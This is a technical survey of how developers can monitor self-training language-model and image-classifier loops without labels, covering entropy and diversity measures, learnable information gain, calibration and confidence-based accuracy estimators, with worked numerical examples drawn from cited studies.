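In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) monitored image classifiers that update themselves on unlabelled photographs. Their alarm counts predictions whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Because the updates changed the scale of the uncertainty scores, they had to reset the threshold repeatedly using 1,000 labelled photographs from the original setting. Their guarantee against false alarms also assumes that any increase since the start in the share of predictions that are right but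 uncertain is no larger than the share that are wrong but confident. This assumption held in nearly all of their tests, but they needed labels to check it.

The alarm caught a model that had collapsed to predicting the same class for every photograph. But the alarm failed under severe image corruption when the classifiers updated only their final layer, so the researchers had to replace uncertainty with a different measure.

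A self-training loop that rewards confidence or agreement also tends to make a classifier's errors confident, whereas a change of lighting in the photographs does not. *AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) tested six methods by which a classifier adapts itself to 15 kinds of image corruption, and estimated the classifier's accuracy from its average confidence. One of the methods, TENT, trains the model to be less uncertain. With TENT on the CIFAR-100 photographs, the estimate was wrong by 17 points when the model adapted to each corruption separately, and by 58 points when it adapted to all 15 in succession. The corruptions were the same in both cases, so the longer period of self-training probably caused the larger error.

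For a second method, the error grew from 28 points to 77. For the other four, it changed by about 3 points or less. The two methods with large increases were the ones whose accuracy collapsed, so the confidence-based estimate failed in the runs where a developer would most have needed it. But Lee and colleagues' own label-free estimate, which corrects for predictions that pile up on a few classes, stayed within about 6 points for both.

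Even the ceiling on accuracy becomes less informative as training goes on. In the divisibility example, true accuracy falls while the ceiling rises from 50% to 75%, because the loop has removed the disagreement that showed some of the answers were wrong.

Signals that are not part of the reward should stay more reliable. Two examples are logical consistency across different questions, which majority-vote training doesn't directly reward, and comparison with another company's model, which the training doesn't change. If a developer adds either signal to the reward, training will optimize for it too, which can make it less reliable.

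### Timing, false alarms and missed alarms

A signal's lead time is the number of training steps between its warning and the start of the decline in accuracy. If accuracy peaks at step 300, a warning at step 200 leads by 100 steps and one at step 450 lags by 150. A lagging signal can still be useful if the developer has kept the checkpoint from step 300, because they can return to it and lose mostly computation. It is much less useful if people have been relying on the model since the decline began.

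An alarm can come well before a collapse without helping to predict it. One set to ring at step 100 of every run would precede every later collapse but provide no information. Falling entropy has a milder form of this problem, because an early fall may precede a collapse but also accompanies improvement. He and colleagues found that entropy fell faster under majority voting than in training with an answer key, even though the majority-vote model did well at first.

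To judge a signal, a developer has to count its errors as well as its successes. Suppose a team tries an alarm on 100 runs:

| | Accuracy fell | Accuracy did not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 correct alarms | 8 false alarms |
| No alarm | 4 missed alarms | 72 correct silences |

The missed-alarm rate is 4 out of 20, or 20%, and the false-alarm rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. A third of the alarms are false. If only 5 runs in 100 got worse and the two rates stayed the same, about 70% of the alarms would be false, so a team whose loops rarely fail may start ignoring the alarms.

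A stricter alarm threshold usually reduces false alarms but causes more missed or late detections. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that their alarm, which limits the chance of any false alarm over a whole run, may be too slow where late detection does more harm than an unnecessary stop.

Filling in a table like this one requires runs whose true accuracy is known, which usually means benchmarks with answer keys. Applying the resulting error rates to a loop without labels assumes that the loop will fail the way the benchmark runs did.

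## Falling entropy and shrinking output diversity

Sharpening makes a model's outputs more alike, and developers can detect this without labels. They therefore often monitor output diversity for early signs of degradation, but outputs also become more alike when training is going well.

### Four measures of diversity

Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over a set of options. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

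H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Entropy is 0 when one option is certain, and ln 2, or about 0.69, when two options are equally likely. Token-level policy entropy is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, averaged over all the tokens in a set of responses. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model in training.) Answer entropy is the entropy of the distribution of final answers across attempts at the same question.

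The two can move in opposite directions. In the divisibility example, suppose every response is ten tokens long. At an earlier checkpoint, the model gives one option probability 1 at nine tokens, and at the other token it is equally likely to subtract the overlap (giving 60, which is right) or not (giving 70). By a later checkpoint, it never subtracts the overlap, but at five other tokens it is equally likely to use either of two wordings that mean the same thing.

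| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level entropy | 0.69 × 1/10 = 0.07 | 0.69 × 5/10 = 0.35 |
| Answer entropy | 0.69 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 0% |

Token-level entropy has risen fivefold while the answers have become unanimous. If the model had settled on always subtracting the overlap, both entropies would match the right-hand column and accuracy would be 100%.

This happens in real models too. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 responses per question from models before and after training with true answers. In one model, ProRL, token-level entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66 and accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. In other models, both entropies fell.

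High token-level entropy doesn't always mean that the next token is in doubt. As *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out, a distribution with one dominant token and a long flat tail can also have high entropy. If one token has 90% of the probability and a thousand others share the rest equally, the entropy is about 1.02 nats, which is higher than for two equally likely tokens.

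The other two common measures compare the text itself. The distinct-n-gram ratio is the number of distinct n-word sequences in a set of outputs divided by the total number of n-word sequences. Self-BLEU scores each output by how many of its short word sequences also occur in the other outputs, then averages the scores. High self-BLEU means repetitive text, so researchers often plot 1 − self-BLEU. Both measures take little compute, but they measure wording rather than reasoning. "The answer is 60" and "the answer is 70" contain six pairs of adjacent words, four of them distinct, for a ratio of 0.67. "The answer is 70" and "I get 70" have a ratio of 1, although they give the same wrong answer.

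### Why training lowers entropy

A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token, and raising a token's logit raises its probability. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trace the fall in entropy to a relation between the tokens' current probabilities and the changes in their logits. For a small update,

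change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log π(v), Δz(v))

where π(v) is the probability of token v, Δz(v) is the change in its logit, and the covariance weights each token by its probability. The covariance is positive if the tokens whose logits rise most are already the likely ones.

*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) derives the rate of change of entropy in a few steps. Differentiating the entropy formula gives minus the sum, over all tokens, of each token's change in probability times (1 + log π). The changes in probability add up to zero, so the 1 drops out, leaving minus the covariance between log-probabilities and their rates of change. Logits differ from log-probabilities only by an amount common to all tokens, so using logits instead gives the same covariance.

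For example, three possible tokens with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% have an entropy of 0.802. According to the formula, raising the logit of the most likely token by 0.1 should lower the entropy by 0.031, and it actually lowers it by 0.032. Raising the logit of the rarest token by the same amount increases the entropy by 0.015.

Reinforcement learning tends to make the covariance positive. Each token gets the advantage of its attempt, which is how far the attempt's reward is above or below the group's average. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the expected change in a token's logit is proportional to its probability times its advantage. A rare token's logit barely changes even when its advantage is high, because the model seldom samples it, while the logit of a common token with the same advantage changes a lot. In verl's *Recipe* (2025), a summary for users of a training library,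 Cui and colleagues report that the covariance stayed positive during training, which would explain why entropy kept falling.

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, work out which individual updates push entropy up or down:

| | Common token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt scored above average | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Attempt scored below average | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

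Here a token is common if its probability exceeds e^(−H), where H is the entropy at that position. In the three-token example the cut-off is 45%, so only the most likely token is common. Most sampled tokens are common, so entropy depends mainly on the left-hand column, which shows the balance between rewarding common tokens and penalising them.

Experiments support this account. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model only on tokens with positive advantages and another only on tokens with negative advantages. Entropy collapsed in the first copy and stayed high in the second. In *UloRL*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) narrowed the cause further by excluding from training the tokens in correct responses that the model already predicted with a probability of at least 99%. Entropy then rose during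 training in all three Qwen3 models they tested, whereas it fell when they trained on every token.

Studies differ on how well the covariance predicts entropy. Hao and colleagues found that the estimate of Cui and colleagues had a rank correlation of 0.04 to 0.08 with the actual changes at individual tokens, compared with 0.61 to 0.72 for their own. But *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) found that the covariance predicted the direction of change in 42 of 44 intervals between saved checkpoints, and came close on the size of the change. The formula is sound but its inputs are hard to predict, which probably explains the difference. Yu and colleagues used the changes in logits that had actually occurred, while Hao and colleagues tested predictions made from advantages.

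The mechanism is especially strong under majority-vote reward, because the rewarded answer is by definition the most common one. Training with an answer key penalises common wrong answers, which raises entropy. Majority voting largely removes this penalty, which would explain why He and colleagues saw entropy fall faster with majority voting than with true answers.

### Entropy also falls when accuracy rises

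Cui and colleagues studied eleven models from four families, all of them trained with true rewards. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. The relation between performance R and entropy H fitted the curve

R = −a e^H + b

where a and b are constants for a given model and task. Performance on this curve is highest when entropy reaches zero. Cui and colleagues take that as a warning, because a model with no entropy left has no room to improve. But an alarm that went off when entropy fell sharply would have gone off in these runs just as they were improving fastest.

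The level of entropy is no better a guide. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on true answers in many ways. Before this training, the model averaged 20.4% on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training variant | Final entropy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without negative-advantage tokens | 0.015 | 42.3% |
| Standard GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| GRPO with a looser upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0% |
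| Without positive-advantage tokens | 0.884 | 42.7% |

Final entropy varies by a factor of 60 while accuracy varies by less than three points. The clipping limit caps how much an update can gain by raising a token's probability. Loosening it from 0.20 to 0.28 multiplied final entropy by 30 and lowered accuracy by one point, so an entropy threshold chosen under one setting could be useless under another. The correlation between entropy and accuracy over the course of training also depends on the task. It was −0.89 on a coding benchmark and +0.63 on instruction following. However, Jin and colleagues found that deeper entropy collapse accompanied greater overconfidence, which is a separate problem from lower accuracy.

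Yu and colleagues came to a similar conclusion with six training methods on two sizes of model, though with only one run of each. GTPO drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training but still raised the larger model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 36% to 71%. The only outright failure was with Clip-Cov, which Cui and colleagues designed to preserve entropy. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, the larger model's accuracy dropped from 60.8% to 0.2%. The failure was easy to see without labels, because responses ran to the length limit and the share containing a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Anyone running a loop can log response length and this share with almost no extra computation.

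Entropy is ambiguous partly because wrong attempts tend to be more uncertain than right ones. When Yu and colleagues compared right and wrong attempts at the same questions, the wrong ones had higher token-level entropy in all 12 trained models, clearly so in 10. Suppose that right attempts have an entropy of 0.2 and wrong ones 0.4. If accuracy rises from 40% to 80%, average entropy falls from 0.32 to 0.24 even though neither kind of attempt has become less diverse. Measuring the two kinds separately would reveal this, but that requires an answer key.

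Answer entropy, which is closer to what developers care about, has the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compares two small Qwen models before and after training with true answers, using 256 responses per question. Answer entropy fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions the original model almost never solved. On the harder questions, the models often became more consistent in giving wrong answers.

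### A fifteen-round test on a questioner–solver loop

All of those runs had true rewards and mostly improved, so they show how often falling entropy would be a false alarm. A run that gets worse can show whether diversity measures catch a real decline. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds in a loop based on *R-Zero*, using the MATH dataset. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15.

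Alongside accuracy, they tracked policy entropy, the distinct-n-gram ratio, 1 − self-BLEU and reward variance. Reward variance measures how much rewards differ among attempts. If each reward is 0 or 1 and the average is m, the variance is m(1 − m), so it is low both when a model nearly always succeeds and when it nearly always fails. All four signals fluctuated from round to round, and none gave a usable warning of the decline.

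Two details limit what we can conclude from this. First, Wang and colleagues introduce the run as *R-Zero*, but their tables list it as a "vanilla" loop without *R-Zero*'s selection of questions. A separate *R-Zero* run peaked in round 9. Second, the vanilla loop rewarded answers that matched the answer key, so wrong pseudo-labels can't explain its decline. The test therefore doesn't show how the four signals behave when a loop reinforces its own mistakes.

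Evidence from the same run also supports measuring diversity. At five checkpoints, Wang and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of the same 500 held-out problems and calculated the entropy over distinct solution paths.

| Round | Accuracy | Solved within 8 attempts | Path entropy | Distinct correct paths per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 1.89 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 1.91 | 2.74 |
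| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 1.85 | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 1.54 | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.17 | 1.41 |

Path entropy can be measured without an answer key, and it fell along with accuracy. Its 3% drop between rounds 3 and 4 would be hard to act on, but by round 8 entropy was 17% below its value at the accuracy peak. There are no checkpoints between those rounds, so the table can't show whether entropy or accuracy began to fall first.

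The most likely reason for the difference is that these 500 problems never changed. If the questions change from round to round, a shift in diversity may come from the questions instead of the model. Developers can remove this ambiguity with an anchor set, a fixed set of inputs that they keep out of training and use to measure every checkpoint. The full *R-Zero* method needs one even more, because it keeps a problem only if at most seven of the ten answers agree. The entropy of those ten answers therefore can't be lower than 0.61, however narrow the model has become on everything else.

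### Learnable information gain

Wang and colleagues propose watching the training data instead. Their measure, learnable information gain, asks how much of a round's data is new compared with the round before. It works as follows:

1. After round t − 1, train a fresh copy of a small language model on that round's questions and answers, treated as plain text. They used Pythia-160M, which has about a twenty-fifth as many parameters as the model in the loop, and trained it for one pass through the data.
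2. Use the small model to score each text from rounds t − 1 and t by its average negative log-probability per token, ℓ(x). Text that resembles the previous round gets a low score.
3. Subtract the previous round's average score from the new round's:

C_t = average ℓ over round t − average ℓ over round t − 1

4. Stop the loop when C_t has been below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row.

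For instance, if C₁ was 0.30, the threshold is 0.03. If the texts average 1.20 in one round and 1.21 in the next, the gain of 0.01 is below the threshold, so the later round counts towards stopping.

The rule worked well on six methods that Wang and colleagues ran for 15 rounds each. *STaR* trains a model on its own filtered solutions, *SPIN* uses self-play, and *R-Diverse* is a questioner–solver method that discourages repetitive questions.

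| Method | Stopping round | Accuracy there | Best round | Best accuracy | Accuracy at round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 4 | 43.0% | 4 | 43.0% | 28.9% |
| *STaR* | 6 | 44.9% | 9 | 45.4% | 36.4% |
| *SPIN* | 6 | 46.6% | 7 | 47.6% | 37.4% |
| *Absolute Zero* | 7 | 47.2% | 9 | 48.3% | 41.6% |
| *R-Zero* | 8 | 47.9% | 9 | 48.7% | 44.3% |
| *R-Diverse* | 7 | 48.4% | 8 | 49.9% | 45.5% |

C_t first dropped below the threshold one to four rounds before each method's accuracy peaked. On average, the rule chose a checkpoint 0.8 points below the best one and 7.3 points above the last one. Stopping based on accuracy on labelled validation problems did only 0.7 points better than the rule. For the vanilla loop, Wang and colleagues place the start of the decline at round 9, six rounds after the alarm. This overstates the lead, because accuracy had already fallen by nearly five points in round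 8.

In further tests, the alarm also came one round before the peak with a Llama model and on a coding task. With only a quarter of each round's data, the rule picked the same stopping round in 78% of resampled trials and was never off by more than two rounds. The alarm came too late, two rounds after the peak, when the loop switched from mathematics to coding partway through and the small model stayed fitted to the last mathematics round. Refitting the small model on the first coding round brought the alarm back to one round before the peak. The whole procedure added between 1.3% and 4.1% to the computing time.

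These results don't include a false-alarm rate because accuracy eventually fell in all six runs, so there was no run in which an alarm would have been wrong. A rule that stopped every loop around round 7 might also have done reasonably well. The evidence does support the claim that C_t adapts somewhat to the method, since it stopped the vanilla loop early and *R-Zero* late.

The measure also has a blind spot that follows from its formula. Wang and colleagues prove that if the small model fits the previous round exactly,

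C_t = KL(new round ‖ previous round) + change in entropy

When a loop is losing diversity, the second term is negative and can cancel the first. Suppose the previous round's texts were spread evenly over four equally predictable types of problem, and the new round contains only one of them. The KL divergence is ln 4, the entropy changes by −ln 4, and C_t is exactly zero, the same as for an unchanged round. C_t can therefore show that a loop has run out of new material, but not whether its output is staying the same or rapidly losing diversity.

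The more serious weakness is that C_t depends only on the text, not on whether it is correct. If a model invented a different wrong method in every round, C_t would stay high and the loop would continue. Wang and colleagues recognise that new text isn't always useful. When they choose outside data to add after a loop has stopped, they use a second score that measures whether a sample looks more like the solver's wrong answers than its right ones, which requires knowing which answers are right. They suggest that ignoring correctness could make the alarm more robust when a learned judge supplies the rewards, since the judge's mistakes wouldn't enter the calculation directly. They haven't tested this, and the alarm would have difficulty detecting degradation if the judge kept accepting new kinds of nonsense.

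They attribute the decline to further training on data that contain nothing new, which resembles a model repeatedly imitating its own most confident outputs and gradually eliminates correct but less likely solutions. The fall in distinct correct paths from 2.64 to 1.41 is consistent with this explanation.

### Loss of rare content

Solutions can disappear even while average accuracy rises. Wu and colleagues counted the questions that models could solve at least once in many attempts, often thousands. After training with true answers, one version of ProRL could solve 48 questions that the original model could not, but could no longer solve 175 that the original could. On a puzzle about counting legs, the first version of ProRL answered 28% of questions correctly in one attempt, compared with 4% for the original. With 1,024 attempts per question, the original solved 40% and ProRL only 30%.

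The losses can build up steadily. Wu and colleagues followed another small model through training and found that the number of lost questions on an olympiad benchmark grew from 22 at step 30 to 61 at step 300. They also found that supervised fine-tuning, starting from a different model, preserved or increased the number of solvable questions on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning on the same data reduced it on four. Further training therefore does not inevitably cause this narrowing.

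Shrinking diversity matters in a self-training loop because training can't reward a correct answer that the model no longer produces. The usual diversity measures are poorly suited to detecting the loss of rare answers. A solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of appearing in eight, so its disappearance would barely change any statistic based on eight samples.

Counting the outputs in each category can also miss a loss within a category. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained small image generators on a mixture of real pictures of clothing and accessories and pictures from the previous generator, some of them randomly altered. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, so a monitor that counted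 bags would have detected no problem. But the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their share in the reference data. The alterations had caused the classifier to label some images of other items as bags, and had scattered the real-looking bags away from the centre of their category.

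## Rising confidence and accuracy estimates built on it

As entropy falls, a model usually becomes more confident in its answers. Several methods use confidence to estimate accuracy on unlabelled data. If a model is 80% confident in each answer and its confidence is justified, about 80% of the answers should be right. These methods often work for a classifier that has finished training, but self-training tends to weaken the link between confidence and correctness that they depend on.

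### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct, and likewise at every other level.

For a classifier, confidence is usually the probability it assigns to the class it picks. For a language model, it could be the share of repeated attempts that agree, a percentage the model states, or the average probability of the tokens it writes. These measures can differ widely. If each token in a 100-token response has a probability of 99%, the whole response has a probability of about 37%, and neither number is the chance that the answer is right.

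Suppose a checkpoint answers 1,000 questions that have an answer key:

| Group | Answers | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| More confident half | 500 | 0.90 | 425 (85%) |
| Less confident half | 500 | 0.50 | 235 (47%) |

Average confidence is 0.70 and accuracy is 0.66, so the model is slightly overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy within each group, weighted by group size. Here the gaps are 5 and 3 points, so the ECE is 4 points.

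The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If every answer had its group's average confidence, the score here would be 0.19. A model that was 66% confident in every answer would have an ECE of zero but a worse Brier score, 0.22, because its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers.

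A developer needs labels to check calibration, ECE or the Brier score. Without labels, the developer can see only the confidence scores, so confidence inflation (a rise in confidence without a matching rise in accuracy) looks the same as a real improvement.

### Why self-training inflates confidence

Several kinds of self-training loop use the model's confidence as the reward. Self-certainty rewards it directly. Majority voting rewards agreement among attempts, which is a common measure of a language model's confidence.

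Confidence can inflate even when the model doesn't get worse. In the earlier example of isolated sharpening, training raised the accuracy of individual attempts. The most common answer's average share of attempts rose from 46% to 100%, but that answer was right on 60 of the 100 questions throughout. Confidence in the vote therefore went from 14 percentage points below the vote's accuracy to 40 points above it.

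Training with an answer key can also cause overconfidence. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and compared the average log-probability per token of its right and wrong responses. Before training, right responses generally had higher probabilities. Training raised the probabilities of both kinds and narrowed the gap between them. They also varied the weight of entropy in the training objective. Overconfidence was worst at −0.001, which encourages low entropy, and grew milder as the weight rose to 0, 0.001 and 0.002. The severity of entropy collapse followed a similar order.

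This is suggestive evidence from four settings on one model. Jin and colleagues didn't calculate ECE, and a narrower gap mainly shows that confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, not how far confidence exceeded accuracy. Majority voting would probably inflate confidence more than their true rewards did, because it doesn't penalise a wrong answer that most attempts share.

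Lee and colleagues' image classifiers provide a more direct measurement for models that train on their own predictions. Expected calibration error (ECE) is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, because overconfidence in one group of predictions can't cancel underconfidence in another. The 58-point gap in their longer TENT runs therefore means that ECE was at least 58 points.

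### Confidence-based performance estimation

Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) uses a classifier's average confidence as an estimate of its accuracy. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to other measures and proves that its estimates are unbiased if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. Perfect calibration means that 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level, so the overall share of right answers must equal the average confidence.

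Suppose a classifier estimates the probability of disease from three patients' X-rays as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. It diagnoses disease in the first two patients but not the third. The chances that its diagnoses are right are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so its estimated accuracy is their average, 80%. Its estimated precision, the share of positive diagnoses that are correct, is the average of 0.9 and 0.8, or 85%.

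CBPE also produces a confidence interval by treating each diagnosis as an independent event with its own probability of being right. In simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true value slightly more than 95% of the time. But Kivimäki and colleagues drew the simulated labels from the confidence scores, which guaranteed good calibration. The intervals account for chance variation in which cases occur but not for errors in the confidence scores.

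Real classifiers often need recalibration first. NannyML's *Estimation of Performance of the Monitored Model*, the documentation for a monitoring package, describes fitting a non-decreasing curve from raw scores to the observed share of positive cases, using labelled reference data that the classifier didn't train on. The package uses the recalibrated scores only if they have a lower ECE than the raw scores on parts of the reference data left out of the fitting.

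Kivimäki and colleagues tested CBPE on classifiers for eight tabular datasets, such as student records and hospital admissions. On new data from the original source, the average error in estimated accuracy was at most 0.41 percentage points. On data from a different source, it was below 4 points for six classifiers and 6.2 points for a seventh. The eighth, trained on data from the online tutoring system ASSISTments, fell from 94.2% accuracy to 58.6%, and CBPE's estimate was off by 31.6 points. The estimate must have been about 90% rather than 27%, because average confidence in the more probable of two classes can't be below 50%.

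The classifier's calibration error had risen from 0.3 to 31.9 points. Across all the tests, calibration error had a correlation of 0.96 with the error in estimated accuracy, or about 0.90 without the ASSISTments failure. CBPE's accuracy estimates therefore depend on the classifier staying calibrated.

### Reweighting for new inputs

Recalibration on old data can fail when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose that when a diagnostic model is 80% confident, it is right for 90% of younger patients and 60% of older ones. In reference data with equal numbers of each, it is right 75% of the time at this confidence, so recalibration lowers 80% to 75%. If four-fifths of the new patients are older, the correct figure is 66%.

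Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE), which Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, adjusts for this in five steps:

1. Collect labelled reference data and unlabelled new data.
2. Train a second classifier to tell which of the two sets an input came from. Let h(x) be the probability it gives that input x is new.
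3. Give each reference example the weight (n_ref / n_new) × h(x) / (1 − h(x)), where n_ref and n_new are the sizes of the sets.
4. Recalibrate the original classifier's scores on the reference data using these weights.
5. Average the recalibrated confidence over the new data, as in CBPE.

In the example, if the sets are the same size, younger patients get a weight of 0.4 and older patients 1.6. The weighted accuracy at 80% confidence is then 66%, which is correct.

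PAPE assumes that the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed, and that the reference data include every kind of input found in the new data. It works best when each input has only a few features, since the weights are otherwise hard to estimate. The first assumption alone doesn't guarantee good calibration, but Białek and colleagues prove that the error in estimated accuracy can't exceed the calibration error that remains on the new data.

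PAPE was tested on 959 combinations of a model and a US census dataset, in blocks of 2,000 people. Errors are given in standard errors, the typical amount by which accuracy varies by chance between blocks of that size. PAPE's average error in estimating accuracy was 0.97, compared with 1.08 for CBPE and 1.62 for assuming that accuracy had not changed. Its advantage was larger for the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of positive cases that the model finds. PAPE's average error for F1 was 0.90, compared with 1.03 for CBPE and 2.53 for assuming no change.

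PAPE helps little when a loop uses the same questions in every round. The reference and current data then contain the same mix of inputs, so all the weights are about 1 and PAPE reduces to CBPE with recalibrated scores. A questioner–solver loop changes its questions, but the new problems can be harder than any in the reference data, and text has far more dimensions than a census record.

Other work mostly uses the same framing. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) estimates the accuracy of an already trained image classifier, using labelled data from the original setting. *DAPPER* (2021) is closer to self-training because it aims to estimate how a mobile-sensing model's accuracy changes while the model adapts to a user, but it too assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed.

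### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), an estimator that compares confidence with a threshold instead of treating it as a probability. ATC sets the threshold on labelled data so that the share of answers above it equals the model's accuracy. If the model gets 660 of 1,000 labelled answers right, the threshold goes just below the 660th-highest confidence score. The 660 answers above it needn't be the same 660 that are correct, because ATC matches only the totals. ATC then estimates accuracy on unlabelled data as the share of answers above the same threshold.

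ATC can therefore work despite poor calibration, as long as the same threshold still suits the new data. On the newly collected ImageNet photographs where ATC was off by 0.8 points, average confidence was off by 18.1 points before recalibration and 6.0 after. But Garg and colleagues built a simple two-feature problem where ATC overestimates accuracy because one feature has a narrower range in the new data. In Białek and colleagues' census tests, ATC's average error was 1.58 standard errors, barely better than assuming no change.

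The ranking of these methods evidently depends on the data. In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion using synthetic data. Simple average confidence often beat more complex estimators, but the results varied widely from case to case.

### A test on chest X-rays

These methods suit medical imaging because labels there often require a specialist. In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for three chest conditions on each of three X-ray collections and tested every classifier on all three. They compared CBPE and ATC with difference of confidences (DoC), which estimates a model's accuracy by adding any change in its average confidence to its accuracy on labelled data. They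 also tested versions of ATC and DoC that handle positive and negative diagnoses separately.

The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy, same collection | Accuracy, other collections | Precision, same collection | Precision, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBPE | 2.4 | 6.4 | 47.1 | 47.6 |
| ATC | 0.3 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 23.6 |
| ATC, diagnoses separated | 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 14.8 |
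| DoC | 0.3 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 19.2 |
| DoC, diagnoses separated | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 15.5 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to CBPE because it used raw confidence scores, while ATC and DoC used labelled images from the original collection to set their thresholds or offsets. However, Flühmann and colleagues found that recalibrating the scores did not systematically improve CBPE, even with a method that greatly reduced the calibration error. The precision results are more worrying for clinical use. No method estimated precision well on the other collections, and a classifier can have high accuracy on a rare condition even when most of its positive diagnoses are wrong.

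In a further experiment, the researchers added white bars to X-rays so that the bars usually accompanied disease, and the classifier learned to rely on them. They then tested it on sets of images where the bars were increasingly misleading. All the methods detected the decline in performance but underestimated it. When the researchers instead varied the share of images showing disease from 5% to 95%, compared with 38% originally, every method had large errors on some measures.

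The methods got the direction right in the white-bar test because the classifier was less confident on the images it misclassified because of the bars. This uncertainty remained because the classifier's weights were fixed, whereas a self-training loop trains it away.

### How the estimates fail in a self-training loop

Suppose the checkpoint from the calibration example continues to train on its own answers. A later checkpoint then answers the same 1,000 questions:

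| Group | Answers | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| More confident | 800 | 0.98 | 520 (65%) |
| Less confident | 200 | 0.68 | 90 (45%) |

Average confidence has risen from 0.70 to 0.92, and accuracy has fallen from 0.66 to 0.61. The ECE has grown from 4 points to 31. The Brier score has gone from 0.19 to about 0.33, worse than the 0.25 a model would get by assigning 50% confidence to every prediction.

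A developer who labelled the earlier checkpoint's answers but not the later one's would get these estimates:

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 66% | 61% | −5 |
| CBPE, raw confidence | 70% | 92% | +22 |
| CBPE, recalibrated on the earlier checkpoint | 66% | 87% | +21 |
| DoC | 66% | 88% | +22 |
| ATC | 66% | 96% | +30 |

The recalibrated figure assumes a straight line through the two groups of the earlier checkpoint. The ATC figure assumes that its threshold was 0.55 and that 960 of the later answers exceed it. Other assumptions would change the numbers, but every method would still show a large gain. CBPE's 95% interval for the raw estimate is about 90.5% to 93.5%, which would also mislead the developer about how certain the gain was.

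The four estimates all come from the same confidence scores, so their agreement adds almost no evidence. The model's accuracy on high-confidence answers has changed, which can't be detected from the unlabelled answers. The relation between questions and correct answers has not changed, though such a change is the usual worry with these methods. Garg and colleagues state that ATC assumes a fixed classifier.

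### Recalibrating every checkpoint

Recalibrating each checkpoint on a labelled anchor set can correct the estimate. If the anchor questions resemble the training questions, the later checkpoint will be right on about 65% of its more confident anchor answers and 45% of its less confident ones. Applying these rates to the 800 more confident and 200 less confident unlabelled answers gives the correct estimate of 61%.

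But grading the anchor answers would already have given an accuracy of about 61%. The confidence scores add little unless the mix of questions differs between the two sets. If half the answers in a new batch fall in the less confident group, the recalibrated estimate is 55%, whereas the anchor set's overall accuracy is still 61%. The recalibrated estimate assumes that a given confidence level corresponds to the same accuracy on both sets, which is most doubtful when a questioner has started writing problems unlike any in the anchor set.

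An anchor set also lets a developer measure confidence inflation by subtracting accuracy from average confidence at each checkpoint. In the example, this gap grows from 4 points to 31. A growing gap shows that accuracy estimates based on an earlier calibration are out of date. It doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen, since both can rise with confidence rising faster.

The main drawback is the number of labels needed. With 400 anchor questions, the margin of error on an accuracy of 61% is about 5 points, as large as the decline in the example. Recalibration splits these labels among confidence levels, so the margin for each level is wider. If 80 of the 400 answers fall in the less confident group, the margin on that group's 45% accuracy is about 11 points.

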